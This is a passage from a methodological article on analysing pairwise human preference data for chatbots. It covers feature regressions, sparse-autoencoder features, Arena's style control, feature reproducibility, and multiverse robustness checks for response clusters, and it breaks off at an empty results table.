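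$$\log\frac{P(a \text{ beats } b)}{1-P(a \text{ beats } b)} = \sum_j \beta_j\,(x_{aj}-x_{bj}).$$

Here each number records a human-readable attribute, such as 1 for a list and 0 for anything else. Each coefficient $\beta_j$ is the score a response gains from attribute $j$ if its other attributes stay the same. Suppose lists have a coefficient of 0.4, safety warnings 0.3 and apologies −0.2. A list with a warning then scores 0.4 + 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.9 higher than a paragraph with an apology, so it should win about 71% of the time.

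Clusters are the special case in which every response has exactly one attribute. Two responses from the same cluster therefore have identical rows, and comparing them adds nothing to the estimates. When a response can have several attributes, a comparison adds nothing only if the two responses match on all of them. A choice between two refusals still helps to estimate the effect of an apology if only one of them apologizes, although it adds nothing to the estimate for refusals.

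Using features also means estimating fewer numbers. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, so giving each combination its own cluster would require 1,024 scores instead of 10 coefficients. This reduction depends on assuming that each feature has the same effect regardless of the others, so that a warning adds, say, 0.3 to a response's score whether it appears in a list, a paragraph or a refusal.

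### Learning the features from the responses

An analyst who chooses attributes by hand can only find preferences that somebody thought to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds the attributes automatically.

The method starts by embedding both responses in a comparison and subtracting one embedding from the other. Ordinary embeddings tend to sort text by subject, but both responses answer the same prompt, so the subtraction should cancel much of the subject with little extra computation. The result is a list of 1,536 numbers that describes how the responses differ but that a reader can't interpret.

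A sparse autoencoder then rewrites each difference as a combination of a few learned features:

$$e_a-e_b \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\,d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction in the embedding that represents feature $j$, and $z_j$ is the amount of it. On average, only 4 of the 32 amounts are nonzero. A positive $z_j$ means that $a$ has more of the feature, and a negative one means that $b$ does. Most sparse autoencoders do not allow negative amounts, but Movva and colleagues found that one with this restriction learned many features twice, once for each side of the comparison.

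Next, a language model names the features. GPT-5 reads five pairs of responses with very high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes them, then repeats this with different pairs to produce five descriptions in total. GPT-5 mini applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the one that best matches the feature's values. They discard the feature if its best description shows no statistically significant match. This left 22 of the 32 features on Arena data, 24 on HH-RLHF and 31 on Community Alignment, a dataset in which people compare four answers that one model wrote to express diverse values.

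The votes enter only in the last step, so they can't influence which features the network finds or what GPT-5 calls them. For each feature separately, the researchers fit

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. They report the result as the change in predicted win rate between having more of the feature and having less of it, at the same length. These figures adjust for length but not for the other 31 features.

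### How much of people's choices the features predict

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. For five of the datasets, they compared the features' predictions with those of a reward model trained on the same data. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering of the comparisons.

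| Dataset | Reward model | Full embedding difference | 32 features | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. Compared with a regression on all 1,536 numbers of the embedding difference, the features keep 84% of the gain.

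On HH-RLHF, the full embedding difference achieves only about half of the reward model's gain, so most of the shortfall is not caused by the number of features. Either the embedding omits what annotators cared about, or a weighted sum can't express it. Doubling the number of features would raise the score from 0.587 to at most 0.647.

Embedding the prompt together with each response didn't consistently improve the predictions. This is only weak evidence that people's tastes are the same for every prompt, because the analyst subtracts one response's embedding from the other's, which cancels much of what they share.

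The features also partly match the reasons people give for their choices. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained why they chose a response, and in about 60% of 5,000 cases a language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the comparison's four active features. With four randomly chosen inactive features, at least one matched in about 33% of cases, so many of these matches could arise by chance.

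Movva and colleagues compared their method with *Inverse Constitutional AI*, an older method that clusters proposed explanations of people's choices. They took each method's ten strongest features on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of theirs had statistically significant effects, compared with 28 of the older method's. The older method's principles tended to be broad, such as answering with "creativity and clarity", and none captured Arena users' liking for headings and bold text. In a regression that included both sets, 34 of the newer method's features and 21 of the older method's remained significant, so each method captured something that the other did not.

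### Jokes on Reddit, neutrality in PRISM

The same feature can help a response in one dataset and hurt it in another. Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so Movva and colleagues couldn't compare the learned features directly. They instead had GPT-5 mini judge 10,000 comparisons per dataset on a common list of features. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Arena users strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone, while PRISM users disliked it, which was the largest effect in that dataset.

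The features learned from each dataset show that the preferred tone differs between datasets. On Reddit, informal language or slang raises the predicted win rate by 7 percentage points, and a joke or one-liner raises it by 3. On HH-RLHF, a neutral tone without profanity raises it by 14 points, and in PRISM a neutral, formal tone raises it by 9.

The reversal combines differences in people, prompts and selection that the coefficients can't separate, so it doesn't show that Reddit users have a better sense of humour. PRISM encouraged its participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is much riskier than in a Reddit thread about cooking. The researchers also kept only Reddit pairs in which the winner had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the loser.

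Community Alignment has a clearer case of prompts affecting a coefficient. Responses that emphasize sustainability have a predicted win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the comparisons, they found sustainability in answers about what to wear to a formal event and how to build a website. The annotators seem to have disliked these mentions because they were irrelevant. An analyst who reported only the coefficient would have drawn a false conclusion about the annotators' values, just as they would from a cluster that mixes welcome and unwelcome responses.

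A single coefficient can also hide disagreement among annotators. In Community Alignment, responses in prose had a predicted win rate 48 points lower than responses with lists, the largest effect in that dataset. But when the researchers let the coefficient vary by annotator, they estimated that 18% of annotators preferred prose.

An analyst can only study features that differ between responses. If both responses to every prompt are equally formal, a regression can't estimate whether people like formality. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but their responses varied in different ways. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

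### Merging written reasons into categories

Vodrahalli and colleagues had GPT-4o propose reasons for people's choices, merged those reasons into 230 categories, and kept 21 as attributes. They shortened the list of topics in the same way, from 3,012 to 74 and then to 21.

They call the 21 preference categories a "canonical basis" that captures more than 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals. This is a much stronger claim than their method supports. The 89% measures only how widely the categories apply, and the researchers didn't test how well the categories predict votes. The 67% that Movva and colleagues report measures prediction, so a reader can't conclude from the two figures that written reasons describe preferences better.

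A survey provides some support for the individual explanations. Fifty people each read 20 comparisons and ticked the reasons why most people might prefer the winning response. They ticked GPT-4o's specific reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8% of the time. But each question listed five specific reasons, including one GPT-4o had written for that comparison. The low use of "other" therefore shows that people usually found a plausible reason on the list, not that 21 categories are enough.

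The categories also combine different properties. On computer science questions, "concise" covers both short answers and brief code, and one of the reasons GPT-4o gave was a single-line function. A one-line function can appear within a page of explanation, so a regression with separate features for short code and short text could give them coefficients with opposite signs.

Categories can still be useful for training. Fine-tuning a small model on comparisons labelled "concise" made its answers 60% shorter. But fine-tuning another model on "clarity", the most common category, lowered its clarity score, possibly because the label is too broad to give the model a consistent direction.

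An analyst could use the 21 categories as attributes in a regression, but would first have to label both responses in every comparison, because GPT-4o's explanations cover only why the winning response was preferred.

### Style adjustment on Arena

Arena's leaderboards use a version of feature regression with attributes chosen by hand. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the original method, called style control. It kept one score per model and added four features of the responses, namely length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The chance that model $m$ beats model $n$ then depends on

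$$\beta_m-\beta_n+\sum_s \gamma_s z_s,$$

where $z_s$ is the difference in style feature $s$, divided by the sum of the two responses' values and then normalized. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token gap count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. Between two evenly matched models, a lead of one unit in normalized length therefore raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%.

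LMSYS warned that this doesn't completely separate style from substance. Answers that reason step by step may be longer and more often right, and the length coefficient then includes some of the effect of accuracy. A model that writes long answers because it reasons well would score lower than it should.

Style control appears to conflict with Movva and colleagues' result for formatting. The three formatting coefficients in the 2024 analysis add up to 0.074, so a response that led by a full unit on all three would have a win rate only about 4 points higher than one that trailed by as much. Movva and colleagues found a difference of 19 points for headings, lists and bold text on Arena, also with length held constant. They used later votes, excluded coding questions and measured formatting differently. Their regression also doesn't account for which model wrote the response, so if better models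 use more formatting, part of the 19 points may reflect better answers.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues have since extended Arena's method to sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that newer models were more emotionally expressive. Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when models answered with web search, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It switched the search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores by default while it studied the difference, and the changelog listed no switch back by late October 2026. A single set of style coefficients evidently can't cover every kind of task.

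In May 2026, Arena added two features unrelated to style. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and found that voters in these chats favoured the response on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena now estimates a coefficient for each bias to keep it from affecting the models' scores. An analyst of clusters could also control for position by adding a term for it to the Bradley–Terry model.

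### The number of features takes the place of k

An analyst who uses learned features still has to choose a granularity. Movva and colleagues had to set both the number of features and the average number active in each comparison. The number of features determines how finely they divide the differences between responses, and the number active determines how much they can overlap. If only one feature could be active in each comparison, the network would in effect sort the comparisons into clusters by how their responses differ.

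They used 32 features, with 4 active at a time, for every dataset. They report that larger values of either made the features more redundant and harder to interpret while hardly improving predictions, but they give no figures for the other settings. They also suggest that more varied datasets may need more features, and that longer responses may need more active ones. To reduce the dependence on these settings, they trained the first 8 features to reconstruct the differences on their own as well as together with the other 24, which encourages a mixture of broad and narrow features.

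Even a set of only 32 features can split one idea across several of them. Seven of the 24 named features on HH-RLHF mention clarifying or follow-up questions. Giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raises the predicted win rate by 7 points, but asking for clarification instead of giving substantive information also raises it, by 3 points. The smaller effect may be due to chance, or the two features may come from different kinds of conversation. An analyst with a coarser set of features might have found one feature for all clarifying questions and reported a single effect.

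The threshold Vodrahalli and colleagues set for keeping a category also affects which categories they report. Based on their published percentages, raising it from 1% of comparisons to 2% would leave 13 categories and remove humour, and raising it to 5% would leave 7. Four of their 21 topics are below 1% in the published table, so what passes even the stated threshold depends on how the researchers counted.

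*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features, trained on the internal activity of GPT-2, an early language model. Some features in a larger autoencoder were narrower versions of those in a smaller one, and others were new. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

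Larger autoencoders can also combine features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with shapes in three colours and three forms. A small autoencoder can use six features, one for each colour and form, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one may learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because training rewards using fewer features at a time. If responses came in three tones and three formats, those nine features would be the same clusters the analyst wanted to avoid.

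They looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the features of a large one. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. They conclude that no single autoencoder size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Their autoencoders were far larger than those of Movva and colleagues and described single texts, so the study doesn't show how much moving from 32 to 64 features would change the reported preferences.

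### Features that fail to recur

Training the same autoencoder again can produce different features, much as k-means can produce different clusters from new starting centres. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different random seed but otherwise identical. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Many recurred in nearly all of them, while a smaller group almost never did.

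The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity. Removing them did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones tended to respond to phrases and broader meanings.

The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they covered much the same part of the embedding space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that features from different runs often describe the same differences along different axes.

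For preference data, this would mean that predictions could survive a new run while the conclusions changed. Suppose one run finds a feature $z_1$ for formality and a feature $z_2$ for detail, with coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5. Another run finds two mixtures of them, $u_1=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2=(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

$$0.5\,z_1-0.5\,z_2 = 0\cdot u_1+0.71\,u_2.$$

Both runs make the same prediction for every vote. In the first, people like formality and dislike detail. In the second, one feature has no effect, and people strongly like the other, which GPT-5 might name "formal and brief". Real autoencoders switch most features off in each comparison, so the runs would match less exactly.

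The amount of training data also affects whether features recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million. The table shows how many features had a close match in the 500-million-token run, for two types of autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B.

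| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The smallest autoencoders reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the largest, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are reproducible. Looser matching can be misleading too. In one case, it matched a feature from the smaller run that responded to medical words with a feature that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

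Ghosh and colleagues advise researchers to check reproducibility whenever they draw conclusions from individual features. Movva and colleagues draw such conclusions using a BatchTopK autoencoder, the less reproducible type in the table, and don't report retraining it with other seeds. Their data contain far fewer than 5 million examples, but they look for 32 features instead of 16,384, and broad features may be easier to find again. Training a 32-feature autoencoder on a preference dataset takes little enough compute that an analyst could repeat it 20 times and see which preferences recur.

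### Features that occur together

Even if every run finds the same features, the analyst may be unable to separate their effects. In LMSYS's style regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 when length was left out and 0.031 when it was included. Answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so the first figure included some of the effect of length. An analyst might still prefer that figure for estimating what happens when a chatbot uses more lists and lets its answers get longer.

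Including both features makes the estimates noisier. If two features have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 between two features increases the standard error of each feature's estimated effect by only 15%. At 0.9, the standard error more than doubles, and the analyst needs about five times as many comparisons for the same precision. Clusters have a similar problem when two properties nearly always occur together, but it is easier to notice because some of the clusters are almost empty.

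Fitting each feature separately, as Movva and colleagues did, avoids the extra noise but can count the same preference several times. In PRISM, three features concern whether a response is identified as coming from an AI. Not mentioning being an AI raises the predicted win rate by 8 points, not identifying as a conversational assistant raises it by 5, and avoiding the phrase "As an AI" raises it by 5. Dropping "As an AI" from a response may change all three features, so their effects should not be added up to predict a gain of 18 points.

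The researchers checked for overlap among the strongest features. They put the top ten on each of five datasets into a joint regression, and 47 of the 50 remained statistically significant. These features therefore don't all measure the same preference, though their individual effects may still be smaller than the separate regressions suggest.

### Effects that don't add up

The most serious drawback is the assumption that each attribute has the same effect whatever else the response contains. Suppose people prefer a list to a plain paragraph 62% of the time, and prefer a paragraph with a warning to a plain one just as often. But a list with a warning reads like a legal disclaimer, so people like it only as much as the plain paragraph. The true scores are then 0 for the plain paragraph, 0.5 for the list, 0.5 for the paragraph with a warning, and 0 for the list with a warning.

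If all six pairings of these four kinds of response are equally common, the regression assigns a coefficient of exactly zero to both lists and warnings. Adding a list helps when there is no warning and hurts by the same amount when there is one, so the two effects cancel. The analyst would conclude that people care about neither, although using four clusters, one for each kind of response, would have recovered every score.

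An analyst can fix the model by adding an interaction, a feature that is 1 only when a response has both attributes. But with 32 features there are 496 possible pairs, and an analyst who tests them all will find some large effects by chance. Attributes can also interact with the prompt, which adds more effects to test. For example, jokes may help in casual conversation and hurt in advice about grief. Including every combination of attributes would give each combination its own score, which is the same as putting each combination in its own cluster.

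## Testing whether a conclusion survives a change of clusters

Analysts who describe responses by clusters or features make many choices that could reasonably have been different. Some social scientists handle the same problem with multiverse analysis, which *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains step by step. The analyst lists the decisions, finds defensible alternatives to each, discards combinations that make no sense, and repeats the analysis with every remaining combination.

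Changing the response clusters changes the items being ranked, so the rankings from two runs may have no items in common. The analyst therefore needs a claim that makes sense whatever the clusters are.

### Stating the claim before clustering

An analyst can check the claim "Annotators prefer formal answers to casual ones" against any set of clusters, whereas "Cluster 7 ranks first" applies only to the set that contains that cluster. The analyst should also specify which prompts the claim covers, the weighting, anything held constant (such as length), and the smallest lead that would matter. A Bradley–Terry lead of 0.04 means that formal answers win 51% of the time, which may be too little to act on.

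At this stage the analyst also draws a few hundred responses at random and asks people to label each one formal or casual without seeing the votes. The labels stay the same in every run.

### Discovering clusters on one part of the data

An analyst who starts without a claim can let the clusters suggest one, but then needs fresh votes to test it. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) give two reasons in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*. The more familiar one is overfitting. Someone who tries several sets of categories and keeps the most interesting set will also keep any patterns in it that arose by chance, and people find it easy to justify a pattern once they have seen it.

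The other reason is that the categories depend on the sample. Egami and colleagues imagine an experiment with four people. If treated, the first two would write about candidates' morals and the other two about polarization. If untreated, the first two would write about taxes and the other two about immigration. Treating the first two people produces texts on two topics, while treating the first and third produces texts on four. The categories for the first person's text therefore depend on who else is treated, but standard methods assume that one person's result doesn't depend on other people's treatment. Similarly, clustering may produce a category of apologetic refusals only if the dataset contains enough of them.

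Their solution is to develop the categories on one part of the data, fix them, and then estimate the effects on the other part, using it only once. They suggest splitting the data in half by default. Halving the votes makes standard errors about 41% larger, so a large dataset may justify a different split. With 113,424 consumer complaints, they used 10% for discovery and 90% for estimation.

Because the second part should be used only once, a mistake discovered there can mean collecting new data. In a survey experiment on how to punish illegal immigration, Egami and colleagues opened the second half and realized that some of their topic labels were wrong. Relabelling the topics would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran the experiment again with 1,000 new respondents. An analyst of a public preference dataset usually can't do that, but might be able to use a later release from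 the same website.

For preference data, all comparisons from one conversation should go into the same part, and preferably all comparisons by one annotator should too. Any step that uses votes to select clusters belongs in the discovery part, including choosing the number of clusters by how well they predict held-out votes.

### Varying the choices

The analyst starts from one main analysis and changes one choice at a time. Suppose the options are three embeddings, k-means or Ward's method, four numbers of clusters, five seeds, and weighting by comparison or by cluster. Changing each choice separately takes 12 runs, including the main one. Trying every combination takes 144, because Ward's method has no seed to vary. Single changes show which choices matter, while the full set can also show that a result survives a new embedding or 40 clusters separately but not together.

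Some variation in the clusters is normal. *One note in three* (2026), a study of notes written by AI medical scribes, found 17, 20 and 21 clusters with three seeds, and between 17 and 54 across 24 combinations of settings. A group of 111 findings about allergies and medication stayed together under only one of the 24 combinations. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) tried 60 settings on screenshots of 73 websites and found between 3 and 12 clusters. It also warns that a new version of the software can change the clusters even if the seed is the same.

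A conclusion can be stable even when the clusters are not. *TRACE* (2026), a study of how to govern AI-assisted research, sorted actions into 56 clusters and then grouped the clusters into broader families. Clusterings from different seeds agreed only weakly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.27 to 0.31, yet about 71% of actions stayed in the same family. That percentage is still too low to show reliably where a particular action belongs.

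Alternatives belong in the same set of runs only if they answer the same question about equally well. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, recommend separate analyses if the alternatives differ in what they measure, or if the analyst can't tell whether they do. Seeds are plainly interchangeable. But comparison weighting and cluster weighting answer different questions, so the 144 runs should appear as two sets of 72. Embeddings of style and embeddings of subject also belong in separate sets. Other cases are less clear, and Linde and colleagues say they struggled to classify the choice of machine-learning algorithm in one of their own examples.

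The analyst should also decide in advance what counts as a failed run, such as one that puts nearly all responses in a single cluster, and report the failures. *One note in three* set two criteria before anyone read the clusters: there had to be 6 to 16 clusters, and none could hold more than 45% of the findings. No setting met both criteria, so the study used the closest one and disclosed this.

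### Comparing runs whose clusters don't match

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 7 in one run need not correspond to cluster 7 in another. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) therefore paired clusters from different runs one to one, using the Hungarian method to find the best overall match. It ran k-means with 50 seeds and four clusters each time. In 42 of the 50 runs, most of the reasoning traces from a model left out of the clustering fell into the same matched cluster as in the main analysis. Pairing works less well if one run has 10 clusters and another has 40, because 30 of the 40 have no partner.

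A more general solution is to give each response its cluster's score in each run, then compare each response's scores across runs. The example below uses invented scores for six responses in two runs.

| Response | Tone | Cluster, run 1 | Score, run 1 | Cluster, run 2 | Score, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Formal | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | Formal | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.0 |
| C | Formal | 3 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
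| D | Casual | 3 | 0.0 | 3 | 0.0 |
| E | Casual | 1 | −0.6 | 3 | 0.0 |
| F | Casual | 1 | −0.6 | 2 | −1.0 |

Cluster 1 ranks last in the first run and first in the second. The two clusterings disagree strongly, since no two responses share a cluster in both runs and the adjusted Rand index is −0.30. But the rank correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.58, with tied responses given the average of their ranks. The claim about tone also survives. Formal responses average 0.40 and casual ones −0.40 in the first run, compared with 0.33 and −0.33 in the second, so the lead for formal responses is 0.80 in the first run and 0.67 in the second.

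The lead is safer to compare than either average, because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. But its size still depends on how well the clusters separate responses by tone. Suppose there are two equal clusters, one 90% formal and the other 90% casual. Their scores differ by about 80% of the true lead, and the averages for responses labelled formal and casual differ by 80% of that, so the measured lead is only about 64% of the true lead. If both clusters were half formal, the measured lead would be zero, even if people cared a lot about tone.

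A few studies already compare conclusions in this way. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) measured how much better people's clusters agreed than a model's did, and found a gap of 0.194 with Ward's method and 0.202 with k-means. *TEA-Time* (2026) is closer to response clustering, because it grouped similar news headlines to treat them as the same item. With 30 to 100 clusters and two embedding models, the correlation between its estimates and the known answers stayed between about 0.93 and 0.97. Jung and colleagues' robustness check, which gave a kappa of 0.71, tested only whether the same prompts stood out.

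### A baseline of random clusters

To see how large a lead can arise by chance, the analyst shuffles the cluster labels among the responses. This keeps each cluster's size but makes its membership random. The analyst then refits the scores and recalculates the lead, and repeats the whole process perhaps 1,000 times.

Random clusters also give a baseline for the rank correlation between runs. This baseline can be above zero because both runs use the same votes. If each cluster holds only five responses, a response's own win or loss makes up a fifth of its cluster's record in both runs, so two unrelated random groupings would have a correlation of about 0.2.

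This baseline can understate how much win rates vary by chance. Suppose there are 20 real clusters of equal size, and 80% of 100,000 comparisons are between two responses in the same cluster. The other 20,000 comparisons give each cluster 2,000 usable appearances, so its win rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Random clusters of the same size lose only 5% of comparisons this way, so the standard error is 0.5 points. A second baseline avoids this problem by keeping the real clusters and replacing every vote with a coin toss.

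### Nine model comparisons under five clusterings

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, used random clusters as a check in a study of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions. The study compared the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten of a leaderboard. A pair is unresolved if the benchmark has too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time with a standard 5% test.

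These are benchmark scores, based on right and wrong answers instead of preferences, and the clusters contain questions. Changing the clusters leaves the models' scores and ranks alone. It affects only the estimate of error, because questions on one subject may favour the same model and so provide less independent evidence than unrelated questions would. Kotawala multiplies the number of questions needed by

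$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average cluster size and $\rho$ measures how alike the differences between the two models are within a cluster.

| Clusters of questions | Number of clusters | Unresolved pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 of 9 |
| Random | 14 | 4 of 9 |
| Subjects, each split in half | 28 | 5 of 9 |
| Subjects | 14 | 6 of 9 |
| Difficulty bands | 4 | 9 of 9 |

Random clusters give the same number of unresolved pairs as no clusters, so the rise to six comes from real similarity within subjects. Leaving out one subject at a time gave six unresolved pairs in 11 cases and five in the other three.

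The models ranked fourth and fifth are 6.6 percentage points apart. Without clusters, 433 questions would be enough to detect that gap. But the gap varies greatly between subjects ($\rho$ is 0.036), and each subject has about 859 questions, so detecting it takes 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark has.

Splitting each subject into its odd and even questions should cut that requirement to about 7,100, which would make the pair resolved again and explain the drop from six to five. The questions are the same, but the formula now treats the two halves of a subject like biology as unrelated, so this clustering is worse than the one by subject. The difficulty bands are also doubtful, because Kotawala built them from the same ten models' answers, and with about 3,000 questions per band even a small $\rho$ has a very large effect. The range from five to nine isn't a margin of error, because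 the clusterings behind it aren't equally good.

### Cutting one tree at many levels

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, combine a shuffled baseline with a change of granularity. They define a crux as a question on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. They asked models to predict the cruxes of their forecasts for 59 basketball games, then discovered the actual cruxes by comparing many forecasts of each game. For each game, they clustered 25 predicted and 25 discovered cruxes together and measured the share of clusters that contained both kinds.

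The average overlap was 13.4%. This figure depends heavily on cluster sizes, because a cluster of one crux can't contain both predicted and discovered cruxes. The researchers therefore kept the clusters fixed and shuffled the "predicted" and "discovered" labels, which gave a baseline of 39.2%. For 15 events from the forecasting website Metaculus, the overlap was 39.9% and the baseline was 70.9%. The Metaculus predictions look three times as good by raw overlap, but they fell further below their baseline, by 31 points compared with 26.

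To vary the granularity, they built one tree of clusters for each game and cut it at many levels, computing a new baseline each time. The overlap was below the baseline at every level except the finest, where each crux is its own cluster and the overlap and baseline must both be zero. They also tried three definitions of a match between two cruxes, and the shortfall for the games stayed between 26 and 28 points. Two random halves of the discovered cruxes overlapped 3.4 times as much as the predicted and discovered sets did, which ruled out the possibility that the discovered cruxes were too varied for anything to match them.

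Reber and colleagues describe the direction of the result as firm, but not the size of the shortfall. A second draw of predictions moved the Metaculus figure by about 10 points, and using a different model to extract the discovered cruxes moved the games figure by about 11. A single model also made all the similarity judgements.

An analyst of preference data could copy this design by cutting a tree built with Ward's method into 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 clusters and generating random clusters of the same sizes at each level.

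### Resampling whole prompts or annotators

Each run also needs a margin of error for the votes. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample from the data with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results gives a 95% interval. If several comparisons share a prompt or an annotator, drawing them one at a time treats related votes as independent. The analyst should instead draw whole prompts or annotators and keep all their comparisons.

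In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge 1,200 pairs of research proposals, six pairs for each of 200 groups of papers. Resampling whole groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling individual pairs, but the ranking of the four models that wrote the proposals was the same in all 10,000 samples.

Annotators can have a larger effect. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared short stories by GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and GPT-5 won 60% of 140 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval would be about 52% to 68%, and the preference would look real. The study's own interval, which accounts for repeated judgements by the same people and of the same stories, is 43.4% to 77.5%, which includes 50%. Judgements varied more between annotators than between pairs of stories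 in 12 of the study's 18 analyses, so resampling only the stories would often leave out the larger source of error.

In PRISM, the analyst can resample participants, which also keeps each conversation whole. To compare two clusterings, the analyst should use the same resamples for both and calculate the difference between the two leads in each resample. Leads of 0.20 and 0.15 may have overlapping intervals and still differ reliably, because both are calculated from the same votes and their errors largely cancel.

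### When runs disagree

The simplest explanation for a disagreement between two runs is noise. If noise is the cause, the interval for the difference between the runs will usually include zero, and the disagreement should shrink as votes accumulate. If changing the seed moves the result as much as changing the embedding does, the analyst has no reason to attribute the disagreement to the embedding.

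With near-duplicates, one run splits a cluster into two parts that have the same win rates against every opponent, yet the order of the *other* clusters changes. This happens mainly with cluster weighting. In a mixed cluster, the two parts have clearly different win rates, or the whole cluster does well on some kinds of prompt and badly on others.

The results may also differ because the runs measure different things. In that case, each result is stable across seeds, and collecting more votes doesn't bring the results closer. If the weighting is the same, the runs probably use different comparisons, which the analyst can check by refitting both on the comparisons they share. In the earlier example of refusals and safety warnings, the coarse and fine clusters give exactly the same result on the comparisons that both could use, so neither result is wrong.

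### Why a majority of runs proves little

Reporting that 83% of runs support a claim can mislead readers. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result for the one most likely to be true. Some runs may be better justified than others, and runs that share data and methods tend to agree for that reason alone.

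Suppose only one of three embeddings supports the claim. An analyst who runs 50 seeds with that embedding and five with each of the others can report that 50 of 60 runs support it. Linde and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which someone reruns an analysis a million times, each time leaving out a different one of a billion observations, and gets nearly identical results.

A majority *against* a claim can be just as misleading. Del Giudice and Gangestad calculate that if an analysis has five choices, each with one good option and one bad one, only 3% of the combinations use all the good options. The other combinations could easily obscure a real preference.

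The analyst should report which choice changes the result and argue whether that choice is reasonable. This matters more as analyses become easier to run. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) had language models independently analyse the same data, and found that changing the model or its assigned persona shifted the results, even among methodologically sound analyses. Anyone who wants a particular ranking of clusters can now generate hundreds of defensible analyses and publish the one that best supports it.

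### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge the result:

- the claim, and whether the analyst wrote it down before seeing the votes
- whether the clusters contain prompts or responses, and which embedding or instructions produced them
- the algorithm, settings, seeds and software versions
- how the analyst split the data, and how many times they used the estimation part
- the number of usable comparisons in each run, and of any responses left unclustered
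- the weighting, and whether the intervals come from resampling prompts, annotators or both
- every run, including failures

The table uses invented numbers to show how the results might look for the claim that annotators prefer formal answers. The dataset has 100,000 comparisons, half of them for estimation, and people have labelled 600 responses from that half. The main run uses a style embedding, k-means, 20 clusters and comparison weighting. "Sorted by tone" is the share of labelled responses that match the majority tone in their cluster. Rows that cover several runs give the range of their estimates.

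| Run | Usable comparisons | Sorted by tone | Lead of formal answers (95% interval) | Rank correlation with main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
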